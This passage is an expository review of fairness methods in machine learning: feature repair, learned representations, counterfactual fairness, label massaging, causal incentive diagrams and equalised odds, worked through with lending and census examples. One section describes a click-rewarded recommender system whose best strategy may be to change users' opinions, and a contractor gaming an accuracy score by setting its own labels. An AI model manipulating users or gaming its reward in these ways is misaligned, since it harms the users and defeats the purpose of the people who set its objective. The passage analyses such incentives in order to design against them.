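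On the census data, repairing across all four combinations of sex and race lowered utility about as much as repairing for sex or race alone, whichever lowered it more. That is encouraging, because in the massaging example equalizing rates for men and women widened the ethnic gap. But the census file is large enough for every subgroup to have plenty of members, which would not be true of a file of 118 firefighters.

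### Learned representations

Repair changes each column by a fixed rule, whereas Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Fair Representations*, learn how to edit the features during training. Their method creates a small set of prototypes, which are artificial people described by the same features as the real ones. It replaces each person's features with a list of probabilities, one for each prototype, that are higher for prototypes more like that person. Every prototype has a score, and a person's prediction is the average of these scores weighted by the probabilities.

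Training places the prototypes to minimise the sum of three penalties, whose weights the designer sets. The first grows with the difference between the groups' average probabilities for each prototype. The second grows with how much information about the original features the new description loses. The third is the ordinary penalty for failing to predict the recorded label.

Suppose there are two prototypes with scores of 0.9 and 0.3. If the average probability of being assigned to the first is 0.4 in both groups, the average prediction in both is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.54. As with squared loss in the previous section, decisions made by applying a threshold to the scores can still differ between groups even though the average scores are equal.

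Zemel and colleagues envisage an impartial body editing the features once, after which companies would train whatever models they liked on the result. To test this, they built a representation of the census data for predicting income and reused it to predict age. Compared with a model trained on the original features, accuracy fell by less than 7 percent and the gap between men and women fell by more than 97 percent. Edited labels cannot be reused this way, because a corrected income label does not help someone who wants to predict something else.

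They also compared their method with a version of massaging. Massaging did well on the census data but much worse on the records of 147,473 patients, where the task was to predict who would spend time in hospital. The learned representations kept the gap low and accuracy fairly high on all three data sets.

Feldman and colleagues later reported that on the German and census data, for any chosen level of fairness, some combination of partial repair and learning algorithm was more accurate than learned representations. The comparison somewhat favors repair, because they could choose among three algorithms and many levels of repair, while each competing method appeared at a single setting. Some of the advantage also comes from how they trained their models, since even before any repair, their plain logistic regression was fairer and more accurate than the one Zemel's group had used as a baseline.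 Feldman's group thinks this may be because they gave equal weight to both label classes.

### Repairing several features together

Features that reveal nothing about group membership separately can reveal it in combination. Suppose half of each group has a high income and half has high debts. In group a, the people with high incomes also have high debts, while in group b they have low debts. Each feature has the same distribution in both groups, so repairing the features one at a time changes nothing. Yet a bank that approves only applicants with high incomes and low debts will approve half of group b and no one in group a.

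*An algorithm for removing sensitive information* (2017), which adjusts features in a similar way, states that adjusting each feature separately makes it independent of the sensitive attribute on its own, but not necessarily in combination with the others. *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018), a review, says the benefits of this kind of editing "rely critically" on how much of the features' association with the group it removes.

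Del Barrio and colleagues avoid the problem by repairing all the numerical features at once. They treat each person as a point whose coordinates are their features, and pair the points in one group with points in the other so that the total squared distance between paired points is as small as possible. This is an optimal transport problem. If the groups are the same size, both points in each pair move to their midpoint, and the two groups then contain the same points.

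When one group is larger, some people have several partners. The method can average these to give each person one new point, but small differences between the groups remain. It can remove them completely by instead splitting each person into weighted copies, one for each partner.

The experiment used five numerical features from the census data (age, education, capital gains, capital losses and weekly hours) and a test sample of 2,500 people. The ratio is women's rate of favourable predictions divided by men's.

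| Repair | Logistic regression: error | Ratio | Random forest: error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.6% | 0.50 | 16.8% | 0.48 |
| One feature at a time | 21.3% | 0.94 | 21.5% | 1.09 |
| Together, one new point per person | 21.8% | 0.94 | 22.7% | 1.10 |
| Together, weighted copies | 20.8% | 1.00 | 20.5% | 1.00 |

For logistic regression, splitting people into copies raised the ratio from 0.50 to 1.00 and added only about a tenth of a percentage point to the error rate. The random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, started out more accurate but lost nearly four percentage points of accuracy. Repairing one feature at a time improved the ratio almost as much as repairing the features together. With logistic regression, the 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio after one-at-a-time repair runs from 0.84 to 1.04, which includes 1, so the danger of combined features,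 though real in principle, barely shows in these data.

These figures come from an experiment that repaired only the test data, after the models had learned from the original features. A model trained on repaired features, as Feldman and colleagues propose, might do better or worse. The most successful version also makes several predictions for the same person. A bank must give each applicant one answer, and these predictions may fall on both sides of its threshold.

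Neither approach to repair handles categories without a natural order, such as occupation or marital status, because no occupation is at the 90th percentile. Feldman and colleagues remove such columns first, and del Barrio and colleagues use only the numerical ones. The loss of accuracy they report from repair therefore leaves out any loss from dropping those columns, which may be larger. Logistic regression on the five numerical features made errors on 20.6 percent of the test sample before any repair, while Kamiran and Calders's ordinary decision tree was wrong about 14 percent of the time on the census data. The comparison is rough, since the two experiments used different algorithms and samples. A bank that kept the categories unrepaired would leave the model some of its best predictors of group membership.

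Researchers are still developing both approaches. *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning* (2025) uses adjustment by rank in rules that assign people to treatments, and *A proposal of smooth interpolation to optimal transport for restoring biased data* (2025) extends the version that moves whole groups of points.

### Using only inputs that the group does not cause

Repair makes the groups' features match without asking why they differed. In 2017 Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, in *Counterfactual Fairness*, made that question the starting point. They call a prediction fair if the same person would have received it had they belonged to another group:

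P(Ŷ_{A←a} = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←b} = y | X = x, A = a).

The subscript A←b means that the person's group is set to b and everything that group membership causes changes accordingly, while everything else about the person stays the same.

A model satisfies this if it uses only inputs that A does not cause, either directly or through other variables. The designer draws a diagram of what causes what, removes every input that A affects, and trains the model to predict the recorded label from the rest. Often few inputs remain, since race and sex can affect schooling, income and much else. In that case, the designer has to estimate hidden causes that do not depend on A.

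In their car insurance example, aggressive drivers have more accidents and also tend to buy red cars. People of one race like red cars too, but are no more aggressive and have no more accidents than anyone else. A model given only the car's colour will overcharge people of that race. If a person's taste for red is the sum of their aggression and an effect of race, a model that also uses race can subtract that effect and recover the person's aggression. As with the music students, the fair prediction needs the sensitive attribute as an input.

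Kusner and colleagues tried two such models on survey data from 21,790 students at 163 US law schools. The task was to predict first-year grades from earlier college grades and law school entrance exam scores. They assumed that race and sex influence all three, so no recorded feature could serve directly as an input. In the first model, a hidden quantity, the student's knowledge, influences the grades and scores, and the model estimates it for each student. The second model predicts college grades and exam scores from race and sex alone, subtracts these predictions from the actual values, and uses the differences as inputs.

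| Model | Inputs | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Full | grades, exam scores, race and sex | 0.873 |
| Unaware | grades and exam scores | 0.894 |
| Remainders | grades and exam scores after subtracting the effects of race and sex | 0.918 |
| Knowledge | estimated knowledge | 0.929 |

Compared with the full model, the root-mean-square error is about 5 percent higher for the remainders and about 6 percent higher for estimated knowledge.

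They consider this label biased too, but train on it unchanged. Because the inputs are independent of race and sex, the model can't learn the part of first-year grades that depends on race and sex, so that part acts as noise. This answers part of the case for editing labels, since a model can learn from a biased label without reproducing the gap between groups. The method works only if the diagram correctly shows how bias enters the data.

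Data can't confirm that a causal model is correct, because infinitely many sets of causal equations fit the same observations. Kusner and colleagues describe the untestable parts of such a model as conjectures. The choice of equations can change how candidates compare. In the invented test scores above, the man with 500 is 100 points above the men's average and the woman with 750 is 200 points above the women's. Subtracting group averages puts her 100 points ahead of him, while repair by rank makes them equal, even though both methods keep the labels and aim to remove the influence of sex.

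### When the groups really differ

Full repair also erases differences that are relevant to the outcome. Suppose members of group a earn $60,000 on average and members of group b $40,000, with the same spread. After repair, an applicant from group a who earns $65,000 and one from group b who earns $45,000 both appear to earn $55,000. If the ability to repay depends on actual income, the model can no longer use a $20,000 difference that would help it predict repayment. Repair worked in the SAT example because the difference in scores did not reflect a difference in ability. The procedure is the same in both cases, and the designer cannot tell from the features which case applies.

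Zemel and colleagues list as an open problem that the outcome sometimes really is related to group membership, and methods that force equality have no good way to allow for it. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) proves that when the groups have different rates of favourable labels, every method of this kind has a minimum level of error. If a model gives favourable predictions to the same share of both groups, that share must differ from the true rate in at least one of them, and the two groups' error rates must add up to at least the gap between the true rates. In the census data, that gap is 19.45 percentage points. The error rates of logistic regression already add up to more than that, which helps to explain why parity reduced its accuracy so little.

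Matching the features does not equalise mistakes either. Wang, Ustun and Calmon (2019), in *Repairing without Retraining*, construct a case in which the same features predict different outcomes in two groups. They measure the false positive rate, which is the share of people with unfavourable outcomes for whom the model predicts a favourable one. Giving the disadvantaged group the same distribution of features as the other group widened the gap in this rate from 25.1 to 43.6 percentage points. A different edit to the disadvantaged group's features alone closed the gap completely. Their method searches for edits like that one and needs no retraining, so a hospital or bank could use it on a model it had bought.

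Stuart Armstrong, a researcher in AI safety, objected in an online discussion to balancing accuracy against the removal of everything that correlates with the group. Race and income are correlated, so a model that knows nothing about race must be partly ignorant of income. He proposed naming certain variables, T, as permitted, and asking for equal treatment only among people for whom these are the same:

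P(Ŷ = 1 | T = t, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | T = t, A = b).

Suppose a bank approves everyone whose income is above a limit, and 60 percent of group a and 30 percent of group b qualify. The ratio of approval rates is 0.5, so the bank fails the 80 percent rule. It passes Armstrong's test if income is a permitted variable, but would fail that test if it rejected some qualified applicants in group b while accepting all those in group a. An outsider can apply the test without understanding how the model works, which was much of its appeal to Armstrong.

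Someone still has to decide which variables to permit, which Armstrong regarded as a social or legal choice. He also conceded that a long list would make the test nearly meaningless, because a flexible model could infer a person's race from the permitted variables. Even a short list can cause problems, because permitting income allows any discrimination by employers to affect the predictions. The comparison with neighbours has the same weakness.

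Some later methods build the distinction into the editing. *Fair Data Pre-Processing with Imperfect Attribute Space* (2026) traces this idea, called justifiable fairness, to a system called Capuchin. The designer divides the attributes into admissible ones, which may influence the outcome, and inadmissible ones, which may not. *CausalPre* (2025) uses a related method for comparison, and its version of that method edits the data so that the sensitive and inadmissible attributes are independent of the label among people with the same admissible attributes. Differences in income can then remain if the designer classes income as admissible. But because the condition involves the label as well as the features, meeting it takes more than hiding the group.

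Other participants in Armstrong's discussion wanted to leave the data unedited. One of them argued that a lender should estimate each applicant's risk as accurately as it can, then openly subsidise the loans that society wants it to make. That would keep the policy from distorting the forecast and make the policy's cost visible. But it would not help people like the SAT candidates unless the forecast accounted for their group.

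## How an edited target can remove the reward for accurate prediction

Feldman and colleagues kept the recorded labels so that a model could still classify people well. A more general argument for keeping them is that training rewards a model for matching the labels, so editing them changes which predictions are rewarded. Some edits leave no reward for working out who will repay a loan.

Suppose 200 past borrowers are split into two groups of 100, and each borrower has either a high or a low credit score. Group a has 60 high scorers and group b has 40. In both groups, 90 percent of the high scorers and 20 percent of the low scorers repaid, so 62 people in group a and 48 in group b repaid. A bank that approves high scorers and refuses low scorers would be right about 170 of the 200, or 85 percent.

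Demographic parity gives the bank no reason to be accurate, since a perfect predictor would fail the test by approving 62 people in one group and 48 in the other. As *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) points out, wrong predictions can improve a model's score on such a test even when the correct labels are known. Any reward for accuracy has to come from the loss, which depends on the labels.

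### What the loss rewards after an edit

Under squared loss, replacing the recorded label Y with an edited label Ỹ changes the best score from E[Y | X = x] to

r(x) = E[Ỹ | X = x].

Squared loss is not special in this respect. Ashurst and colleagues note that the same holds for cross-entropy, another common loss for training classifiers.

To see how much the features are worth, compare this model with one that has no features and must give everyone the same score. The best single score is the average label, and its expected loss is the variance of the labels. Using the features lowers the loss by

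gain = Var(E[Ỹ | X]),

the variance of the best scores. The gain is large when the best scores differ widely between people, and zero when they are all the same.

The recorded labels average 110/200 = 0.55, so a model without features has a loss of 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.2475. A model that uses the credit score predicts 0.9 for high scorers and 0.2 for low scorers, and its loss is 0.125. Using the score therefore reduces the loss by 0.1225, or about half.

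Suppose the bank now changes all 90 defaults to repayments. Every edited label is 1, so the best score for everyone is 1 and the gain is zero. Or suppose it draws each label by lottery, giving everyone a 55 percent chance of a favourable one. No feature helps predict the result, so the best score for everyone is 0.55 and the gain is again zero. In both cases the groups have equal rates of favourable labels (on average, for the lottery), and the bank treats every applicant alike. Better credit histories, more data or an improved algorithm could not lower the loss further.

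These are extreme edits, and nobody in the research covered so far recommends them. But requiring parity and a low loss on the edited labels does not rule them out, so a method that edits labels needs another condition to preserve the reward for accurate prediction.

### Labels flipped at random

Random errors show how the reward shrinks as the labels move away from the recorded outcomes. Suppose someone flips each label with probability ρ, regardless of whose it is. Write η(x) for the share of people with features x who really repaid. *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* (2015) gives the share who have favourable labels after the flips:

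(1 − 2ρ) × η(x) + ρ.

At ρ = 0.1, the figure for high scorers falls from 90 to 82 percent and the figure for low scorers rises from 20 to 26 percent. The gap between them shrinks from 70 points to 56, or 1 − 2ρ = 0.8 times its original size.

Accuracy shrinks in the same way. A prediction matches the label if it is correct and the label was not flipped, or if it is wrong and the label was flipped, so measured accuracy is ρ + (1 − 2ρ) × real accuracy. The table compares the bank's rule with approving everyone, which is right 55 percent of the time.

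| Flip probability ρ | Approve high scorers | Approve everyone | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85% | 55% | 30 points |
| 0.1 | 78% | 54% | 24 points |
| 0.25 | 67.5% | 52.5% | 15 points |
| 0.4 | 57% | 51% | 6 points |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 0 points |

*Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (2015) similarly shows that correcting zero-one loss for symmetric flips only rescales and shifts it. The gain under squared loss falls faster because it is a variance, so it is multiplied by (1 − 2ρ)². At ρ = 0.4, only 4 percent of the gain remains.

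A smaller reward can still favor accurate predictions. At any ρ below one half, high scorers still have better labels than low scorers, and a bank with a threshold of 1/2 makes the same decisions as before. *Sparse Robust Classification via the Kernel Mean* (2015) proves that one simple classifier, which uses the average of the training examples, is exactly as accurate after such flips as before. More generally, according to *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026), if the loss is symmetric and data is unlimited, the best classifier for the flipped labels is also the best for the original ones. A loss is symmetric if its total over all possible labels is the same for every prediction, as with zero-one loss.

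A real bank has limited data, though. The difference between two rules shrinks but the random variation in the measurements does not, so at ρ = 0.4 the bank would need roughly 1/0.2² = 25 times as many records to detect the difference. A higher ρ can also change lending decisions when the threshold isn't 1/2. The cautious lender from earlier, which approves only people who score above 0.8, would accept high scorers at ρ = 0.1, but at ρ = 0.2 the highest score falls to 0.74 and the lender refuses everyone.

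Random flips are a poor way to achieve parity. Flipping each label with probability ρ multiplies both the gap between the groups' label rates and the reward for accuracy by 1 − 2ρ. A flip probability of 0.1 would meet the 80 percent rule, since the rates would be 59.6 and 48.4 percent. But closing the gap completely takes ρ = 1/2, which makes the labels pure chance. Massaging avoids this because it flips selected people's labels instead of random ones.

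### Massaging the bank's labels

The gap in the recorded labels is 14 percentage points, so massaging requires 0.14 × 100 × 100 / 200 = 7 pairs of label flips. In group b, it relabels the four high scorers who defaulted as having repaid, then does the same for three of the low scorers who defaulted. In group a, it relabels seven of the eight low scorers who repaid as having defaulted.

| | a, high score | a, low score | b, high score | b, low score |
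|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60 | 40 | 40 | 60 |
| Recorded repayments | 54 | 8 | 36 | 12 |
| Favourable labels after massaging | 54 | 1 | 40 | 15 |

Each group now has 55 favourable labels, but the bank's model still approves 60 people in group a and 40 in group b, because in both groups high scorers still have mostly favourable labels and low scorers mostly unfavourable ones.

Measured accuracy nevertheless rises from 85 to 89 percent. The bank's rule predicts that high scorers repay and low scorers don't. Eleven of the fourteen flips made a label agree with this rule and three made a label disagree with it, so the number of labels that agree rises from 170 to 178. The gain comes entirely from changing labels, and the bank predicts actual repayment no better than before.

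The reward for using the credit score has also grown. After the edit, 94 percent of high scorers and 16 percent of low scorers have favourable labels, so the gain is 0.39², or about 0.152, up from 0.1225. Massaging has increased the reward for agreeing with the ranker used to choose the flips. If the model doesn't know a person's group, the gap between the groups' average predictions even widens slightly, from 14 points to 15.6.

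Equal labels don't guarantee equal decisions with other methods either. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of information sheets on fairness methods, notes that one method that edits labels and features together guarantees fairness for the data set but not for the model's outcomes.

The example makes massaging look less effective than it can be, because the credit score has only two values. Suppose a finer score puts ten of group b's low scorers, and nobody from group a, in a middle band where four out of ten repaid. Massaging would choose its last three promotions from this band. Seven of the ten would then have favourable labels, and the model would approve all ten. Approvals would be 60 in group a and 50 in group b, and accuracy on the recorded labels would fall only from 85 to 84 percent. Massaging changes decisions when many people are near the borderline, which is more likely with the detailed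 records that banks hold. Kamiran and Calders got much smaller gaps in the predictions on the census data.

Feature repair would replace each person's credit score with one based on their rank within their own group. Because there are only two scores, many people tie. Suppose the bank breaks ties at random and approves the top half of each group. It approves 50 high scorers in group a, and all 40 high scorers and 10 low scorers in group b. Its decisions are correct for 78 people in each group.

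| What the bank does | Accuracy on the training labels | Accuracy on the recorded labels | Approvals in a and b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the data as recorded | 85% | 85% | 60 and 40 |
| Massages the labels | 89% | 85% | 60 and 40 |
| Labels everyone a repayer | 100% | 55% | 100 and 100 |
| Ranks people within groups, keeps the labels | 78% | 78% | 50 and 50 |

A model trained on the ranks would choose a slightly different cut-off. The middle fifth of each group is made up of high scorers in group a and low scorers in group b, and 22 of these 40 people repaid. Since that is more than half, a threshold of 1/2 approves them all. The bank would then accept 60 people in each group and be right 79 percent of the time.

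Ranking these options only by their accuracy on the training labels would put them almost in reverse order. Labelling everyone a repayer would come first, even though it produces the least accurate decisions. The last would be ranking within groups, the only option that equalises approvals while still distinguishing good borrowers from bad ones. Ranking within groups also keeps most of the reward for accurate prediction. Its best scores are 0.9 for the top two fifths of each group, 0.55 for the middle fifth and 0.2 for the rest. These give a gain of 0.098, or 80 percent of the gain from the original scores.

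### Reading incentives from a diagram

We could calculate the gain in the examples so far because we knew every frequency. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) shows how to identify possible incentives before training a model, using a diagram of what affects what, called a causal influence diagram. One node represents the decision, which here is the prediction, and another represents the utility, which is whatever training maximises. The other nodes are facts about the world. Arrows into the decision show what information the model receives.

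An incentive in this sense is a property of the rule that scores best, and identifying one requires no assumptions about how the model works inside. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, see this as the approach's main advantage for fairness, because it lets researchers assess a whole way of training models instead of checking each finished model.

Two of their concepts matter here:

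- A variable has **value of information** if the best achievable utility is higher when the model can see it.
- There is a **response incentive** on a variable if every optimal rule would, in at least some cases, make a different decision when something changed that variable.

In the main fairness example, a university predicts applicants' grades to decide whom to admit. Race affects which high school a student attends, which affects the quality of their education and, in turn, their university grades. Gender affects none of these. The model takes each applicant's gender and high school as input, and training rewards it for predicting the actual grade.

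The high school has value of information because it helps predict grades, and gender has none. Race has a response incentive even though it is not an input to the model. If an applicant had been of another race, they might have gone to a different school, and the best rule would then have predicted a different grade. Everitt and colleagues prove that when a sensitive attribute has a response incentive, every optimal rule fails Kusner and colleagues' test of counterfactual fairness.

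Their remedy is to withhold the high school from the model and keep the target. The model then has no way to respond to race, so the response incentive disappears. But race now has value of information, because a model without the high school would predict better if it knew an applicant's race. Everitt and colleagues treat this as a warning that if another input is correlated with race, the model will learn to use it and the unfairness will return.

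The remedy greatly reduces accuracy in this example. Gender is the only remaining input and does not help predict grades, so the best the model can do is predict the same grade for everyone. But the target is still the real grade, so training would still reward better information. If the university found an input that predicts grades and that race does not affect, adding it would lower the loss.

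Now suppose the university keeps the high school as an input and gives every past student the same grade in the training data. That also removes the response incentive on race, since the best rule predicts that grade whatever the school. But then no input has value of information, not even a perfect measure of the student's ability. A constant target removes every way race can affect the prediction, including legitimate ones, whereas withholding a feature removes only one.

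Massaging adds an arrow from group to label in the diagram, because it promotes people in group b and demotes people in group a. In the bank's recorded data, group membership affects the credit score and the score affects repayment, with no other connection between group and repayment. Once a model uses the score, adding group doesn't improve its predictions, and the lowest possible loss is 0.125 with or without it. After massaging, a high scorer has a favourable label 90 percent of the time in group a and 100 percent of the time in group b. For low scorers, the figures are 2.5 and 25 percent. Adding group to the score now reduces the lowest possible loss from 0.095 to 0.088.

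Massaging therefore gives the sensitive attribute value of information that it lacked before. If the bank withholds the attribute, as Kamiran and Calders recommend, training rewards the model for reconstructing it from proxies. That need not harm group b, whose members would get higher scores than people in group a with the same credit score. But it conflicts with the aim of people who use massaging, who want decisions that do not depend on group membership.

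The diagrams can also support changing a label. Carey and colleagues describe a model that predicts car accidents from a driver's address and marital status. In their invented example, race affects where people live, and the address affects how many accidents get recorded, but not how many happen. A model trained on recorded accidents has a response incentive on race because the address helps it predict the records. If the developer could replace the recorded accidents with the real ones, the address would become useless for prediction and the incentive would disappear. The model would still be rewarded for predicting real accidents, so an input such as age, which affects accidents in this example, would be worth adding. The argument against editing labels is therefore much weaker when the edit brings an incorrect label closer to the true outcome.

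Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot compare the strength of different incentives and that the user must know the causal relationships. For the bank, the diagram after massaging shows that group membership may be worth knowing, but only the calculation shows that knowing it lowers the loss by less than a tenth.

### When one party sets the labels and is scored on them

The reward for accuracy also disappears if the same party chooses the labels and the predictions. If a bank paid a contractor according to measured accuracy and let it prepare the labels, the contractor could approve everyone born on an even-numbered day of the month, then label those people repayers and the rest defaulters. Every prediction would match its label, so the loss would be zero, as it would be with any other rule used this way. Approval rates would also be about equal across race and sex, because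 birthdays are unrelated to either.

Everitt and colleagues describe an instrumental control incentive, which can arise when a decision affects a variable that in turn affects the utility. Their example is a system that recommends posts and earns its reward from clicks. The posts can change a user's opinions, and a user with stronger emotions may click more readily, so the best strategy may involve changing the user. They suggest rewarding the system for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions. The system can then no longer raise its reward by changing the user.

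The contractor's predictions affect the labels, which affect its pay. The comparable remedy is to have someone else set the labels before the contractor chooses a rule. Massaging, as Kamiran and Calders describe it, meets half of this condition, since the labels are final before the last model is trained. But a bank might try several ways of editing the labels and keep the one that gives the highest measured accuracy. Among the options in the table above, that would be labeling everyone a repayer.

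### Keeping edited labels close to the recorded ones

Defenders of label editing can reply that real methods change few labels, and changing fewer labels does limit how much accuracy can be lost. If a method changes a share f of the labels, any rule's accuracy on the edited labels is within f of its accuracy on the recorded ones. The most accurate rule on the edited labels is therefore at most 2f less accurate on the recorded labels than the best available rule.

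The bank flips 14 of 200 labels, so f = 7 percent and massaging could lower accuracy by at most 14 points. In the example, it didn't lower accuracy at all. Labelling everyone a repayer changes 45 percent of the labels, which raises the limit to 90 points, too high to protect accuracy. Feldman and colleagues note that earlier work on editing labels aimed to keep the number of changes small. Limiting changes matters for the incentive to predict accurately as well as for the truthfulness of the records.

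The target labels of Kehrenberg and colleagues stay tied to the recorded ones in another way, because training converts each prediction back into one about the recorded label. The conversion is a straight line with a different slope for each group:

slope = P(Y = 1 | Ỹ = 1, A) − P(Y = 1 | Ỹ = 0, A).

If the slope were zero, the loss would be the same whatever the model predicted, as with a flip probability of one half. On the census data with race as the sensitive attribute, the slope is 0.74 for the disadvantaged group and 0.93 for the other, so most of the reward for predicting recorded outcomes remains. Kehrenberg and colleagues warn that if only half of the people with favourable recorded labels had favourable target labels, the predictions would look random when compared with the recorded labels, so they keep this share as high as the target rate allows.

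A more explicit safeguard comes from Calmon, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Optimized Data Pre-Processing for Discrimination Prevention*. Their method edits features and labels together, according to probabilities that depend on a person's group, features and recorded label. When the model is in use, the method edits each new applicant's features too. It chooses the probabilities to satisfy three requirements:

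1. **Discrimination.** The groups' rates for each edited label must be nearly equal. In one version, the ratio between any two groups may differ from 1 by at most a set amount, ε.
2. **Distortion.** Every possible change to a record has a penalty, and the expected penalty for each kind of person must stay below a limit.
3. **Utility.** Subject to the first two, the edited data as a whole should be as statistically similar as possible to the original data.

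Calmon and colleagues call the distortion limit "an essential component". Without it, they explain, the method could replace each person's record with that of someone drawn at random from the whole population. The edited data would have the same overall distribution as the original, so utility would be perfect. The groups would match perfectly too, since everyone's new record would come from the same pool.

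In the bank's case, this would make approvals random in a way that is hard to detect. Each random record includes both a credit score and its original label, so high scores still go with repayment in the edited table. A model trained on the table would approve high scorers and have a measured accuracy of about 85 percent. But each new applicant would receive a random score and so have an even chance of approval, whatever their real score, and the bank would be right about half the time. The edited data would still pass a check that they look like the original data. The distortion limit prevents this by penalizing or forbidding large changes to any one person's record.

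The researchers tested the method on about 5,000 records from the Compas data on reoffending. Changing a label from "did not reoffend" to "reoffended" had a penalty of 10,000, which practically ruled it out. The opposite change had a penalty of 2, and moving someone to the next age category had a penalty of 1. With ε set to 0.1 and a distortion limit of 0.5, the share of African-American men labelled as reoffending fell from 59.3 to 40.4 percent, and the share of white men fell from 43.0 to 40.4 percent. The shares for women did not change. (These figures don't quite fit together. A penalty of 2 and a limit of 0.5 should allow the method to clear at most a quarter of the reoffending labels in any group, but the drop for African-American men needs nearly a third.)

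Limiting distortion restricts how much fairness the edit can achieve. When Calmon and colleagues lowered the limit to 0.25, they found no solution with ε below about 0.2. The limit's protection also depends on which changes it penalizes. In tests on the census data, a later version set maximum probabilities for lowering someone's income label and for changing their age, and banned larger changes to age or education. Raising someone's income label had no penalty if their age and education stayed the same. The distortion limit therefore allowed the method to label everyone a high earner, and only the utility requirement discouraged this.

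### Testing on labels nobody has edited

The simplest way to detect whether editing has removed the reward for accurate prediction is to keep the recorded labels and test the model against them. A model that labels everyone a repayer then scores 55 percent instead of 100. Kamiran and Calders tested their models this way. Calmon and colleagues did too in their conference paper, *Optimized Pre-Processing for Discrimination Prevention*, where they trained on edited labels and measured how well the predictions ranked people by their recorded outcomes.

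On the Compas data, their method brought discrimination close to the target but lost more accuracy than the learned representations of Zemel and colleagues, which do not change the labels. They think their method's limits on distortion may explain this, and say that loosening them could raise accuracy. So a tight limit on distortion does not always preserve accuracy. It keeps each record close to the original, but when the groups must also match, the few changes still allowed may disturb the relationship between features and outcomes.

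The bank can test the model on the recorded labels to measure how much accuracy it has lost, but the test does not change what training rewards. To change that, somebody has to look at the result and choose a different edit. The test also requires the recorded labels, which an outside company would not have if it received only the edited table.

### When the edited features carry no information

Editing the features can also remove the reward. If the edited features X̃ are unrelated to repayment, E[Y | X̃] is 0.55 for everyone and the gain is zero, as with a lottery. This nearly happened on the German credit data, where full repair left the model no better than a coin toss.

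*The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) proves that some fairness requirements make this unavoidable. It considers features that must have the same distribution in the two groups, both overall and among people with the same outcome. When the groups' rates of favourable outcomes differ, such features are useless for prediction.

The reason takes only a few lines. Let p_a and p_b be the repayment rates in the two groups. By the second condition, the features have one distribution, f₁, among all repayers and another, f₀, among all defaulters. The distribution in group a is then p_a f₁ + (1 − p_a) f₀, and in group b it is p_b f₁ + (1 − p_b) f₀. By the first condition these are equal, and subtracting one from the other gives

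(p_a − p_b)(f₁ − f₀) = 0.

Since the repayment rates differ, f₁ must equal f₀. Repayers and defaulters then look exactly alike.

Feature repair aims only at the first condition, so it can keep some useful information. In the bank example, the ranks still separate people with a 90 percent chance of repaying from people with a 20 percent chance. But they fail the second condition, because 36 of the 48 repayers in group b are in the top two fifths of their group, compared with only 36 of the 62 in group a. *The Pokémon Theorem* concludes that useful features cannot fully satisfy both conditions.

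A bank that reduces its features to noise and one that labels everyone a repayer both approve every applicant and are right 55 percent of the time. But the first bank kept its recorded labels, so it measures a loss of 0.2475 and an accuracy of 55 percent on its training data, and any informative feature it adds will improve both figures. The second bank measures a loss of zero and an accuracy of 100 percent against its edited labels, and no new feature can improve either.

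## What an organisation gains from an accurate predictor

A bank that trains a model also decides whether to buy better credit records or hire more analysts. It will pay for these only if better predictions raise its profits. A fairness requirement on the bank's decisions changes how much profit it gains from better predictions.

### Careless selection and equalised odds

Hardt, Price and Srebro object in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) that demographic parity rules out perfect prediction when groups repay at different rates. They also object that it lets a lender choose borrowers carefully in one group and carelessly in the other. This can happen without ill will, they note, because the lender may have little training data on one group.

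Their alternative is **equalised odds**, which lets decisions differ between groups only as far as the outcomes do:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b, Y = y) for y = 0 and y = 1.

**Equalised odds** requires that people who repay have the same chance of approval in both groups, and that people who default do too. A weaker condition, **equal opportunity**, covers only the people who repay. A perfect predictor of the recorded label always meets both conditions.

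The bank with 200 past borrowers shows how this affects the value of information. If the bank approves only the high scorers, it accepts 54 of the 62 repayers in group a (87 percent) but only 36 of the 48 in group b (75 percent), so this rule fails both conditions. The table gives the largest number of correct decisions the bank can make under each requirement, first when it knows only credit scores and group membership, and then when it knows exactly who will repay.

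| Requirement | Score and group known | Repayment known | Gain from knowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 170 | 200 | 30 |
| Demographic parity | 158 | 186 | 28 |
| Equal opportunity | 163 | 200 | 37 |
| Equalised odds | 162 | 200 | 38 |

To satisfy equalised odds, the bank would use a lottery to refuse 12 percent of group a's high scorers and approve about 7 percent of group b's low scorers. It would lose money on these decisions, and better information would make them unnecessary. Under demographic parity, the bank still gains by choosing well within each group, because defaults cost it money. But it would still make 14 mistakes, however much it learned.

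Hardt and colleagues say that equalised odds moves the "burden of uncertainty" from the protected group to the decision-maker. If a lender uses one threshold for everybody, creditworthy people in a small group may get few loans because the scores predict that group badly, and the lender has little reason to find out more about them. Under equalised odds, the lender can classify everyone only as well as it classifies the group that is hardest to predict, so poor predictions for a small group reduce the lender's profits on all its customers.

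Hardt and colleagues used 301,536 US credit scores from 2003 to estimate how much profit a lender would lose under each fairness requirement, assuming it profits only from people with at least an 82 percent chance of not defaulting. The lender would earn 99.3 percent of the maximum profit with a single threshold for all races, 92.8 percent under equal opportunity, 80.2 percent under equalised odds and 69.8 percent under demographic parity. These calculations hold the scores fixed, so they do not show whether a lender would respond by buying better data or by lending less. Any reward for accuracy is also a reward for predicting the label as recorded, including its errors, which is why Hardt and colleagues advise choosing a reliable label.

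### When better predictions cost money

In *“Un”Fair Machine Learning Algorithms*, Fu, Aseri and colleagues (2022) dispute the incentive claim. In their model, a firm accepts or rejects candidates from a regular group and a protected group of equal size. It earns money on good candidates and loses money on bad ones. The firm chooses how much effort, s, to put into prediction, and each further unit of effort costs more than the last.

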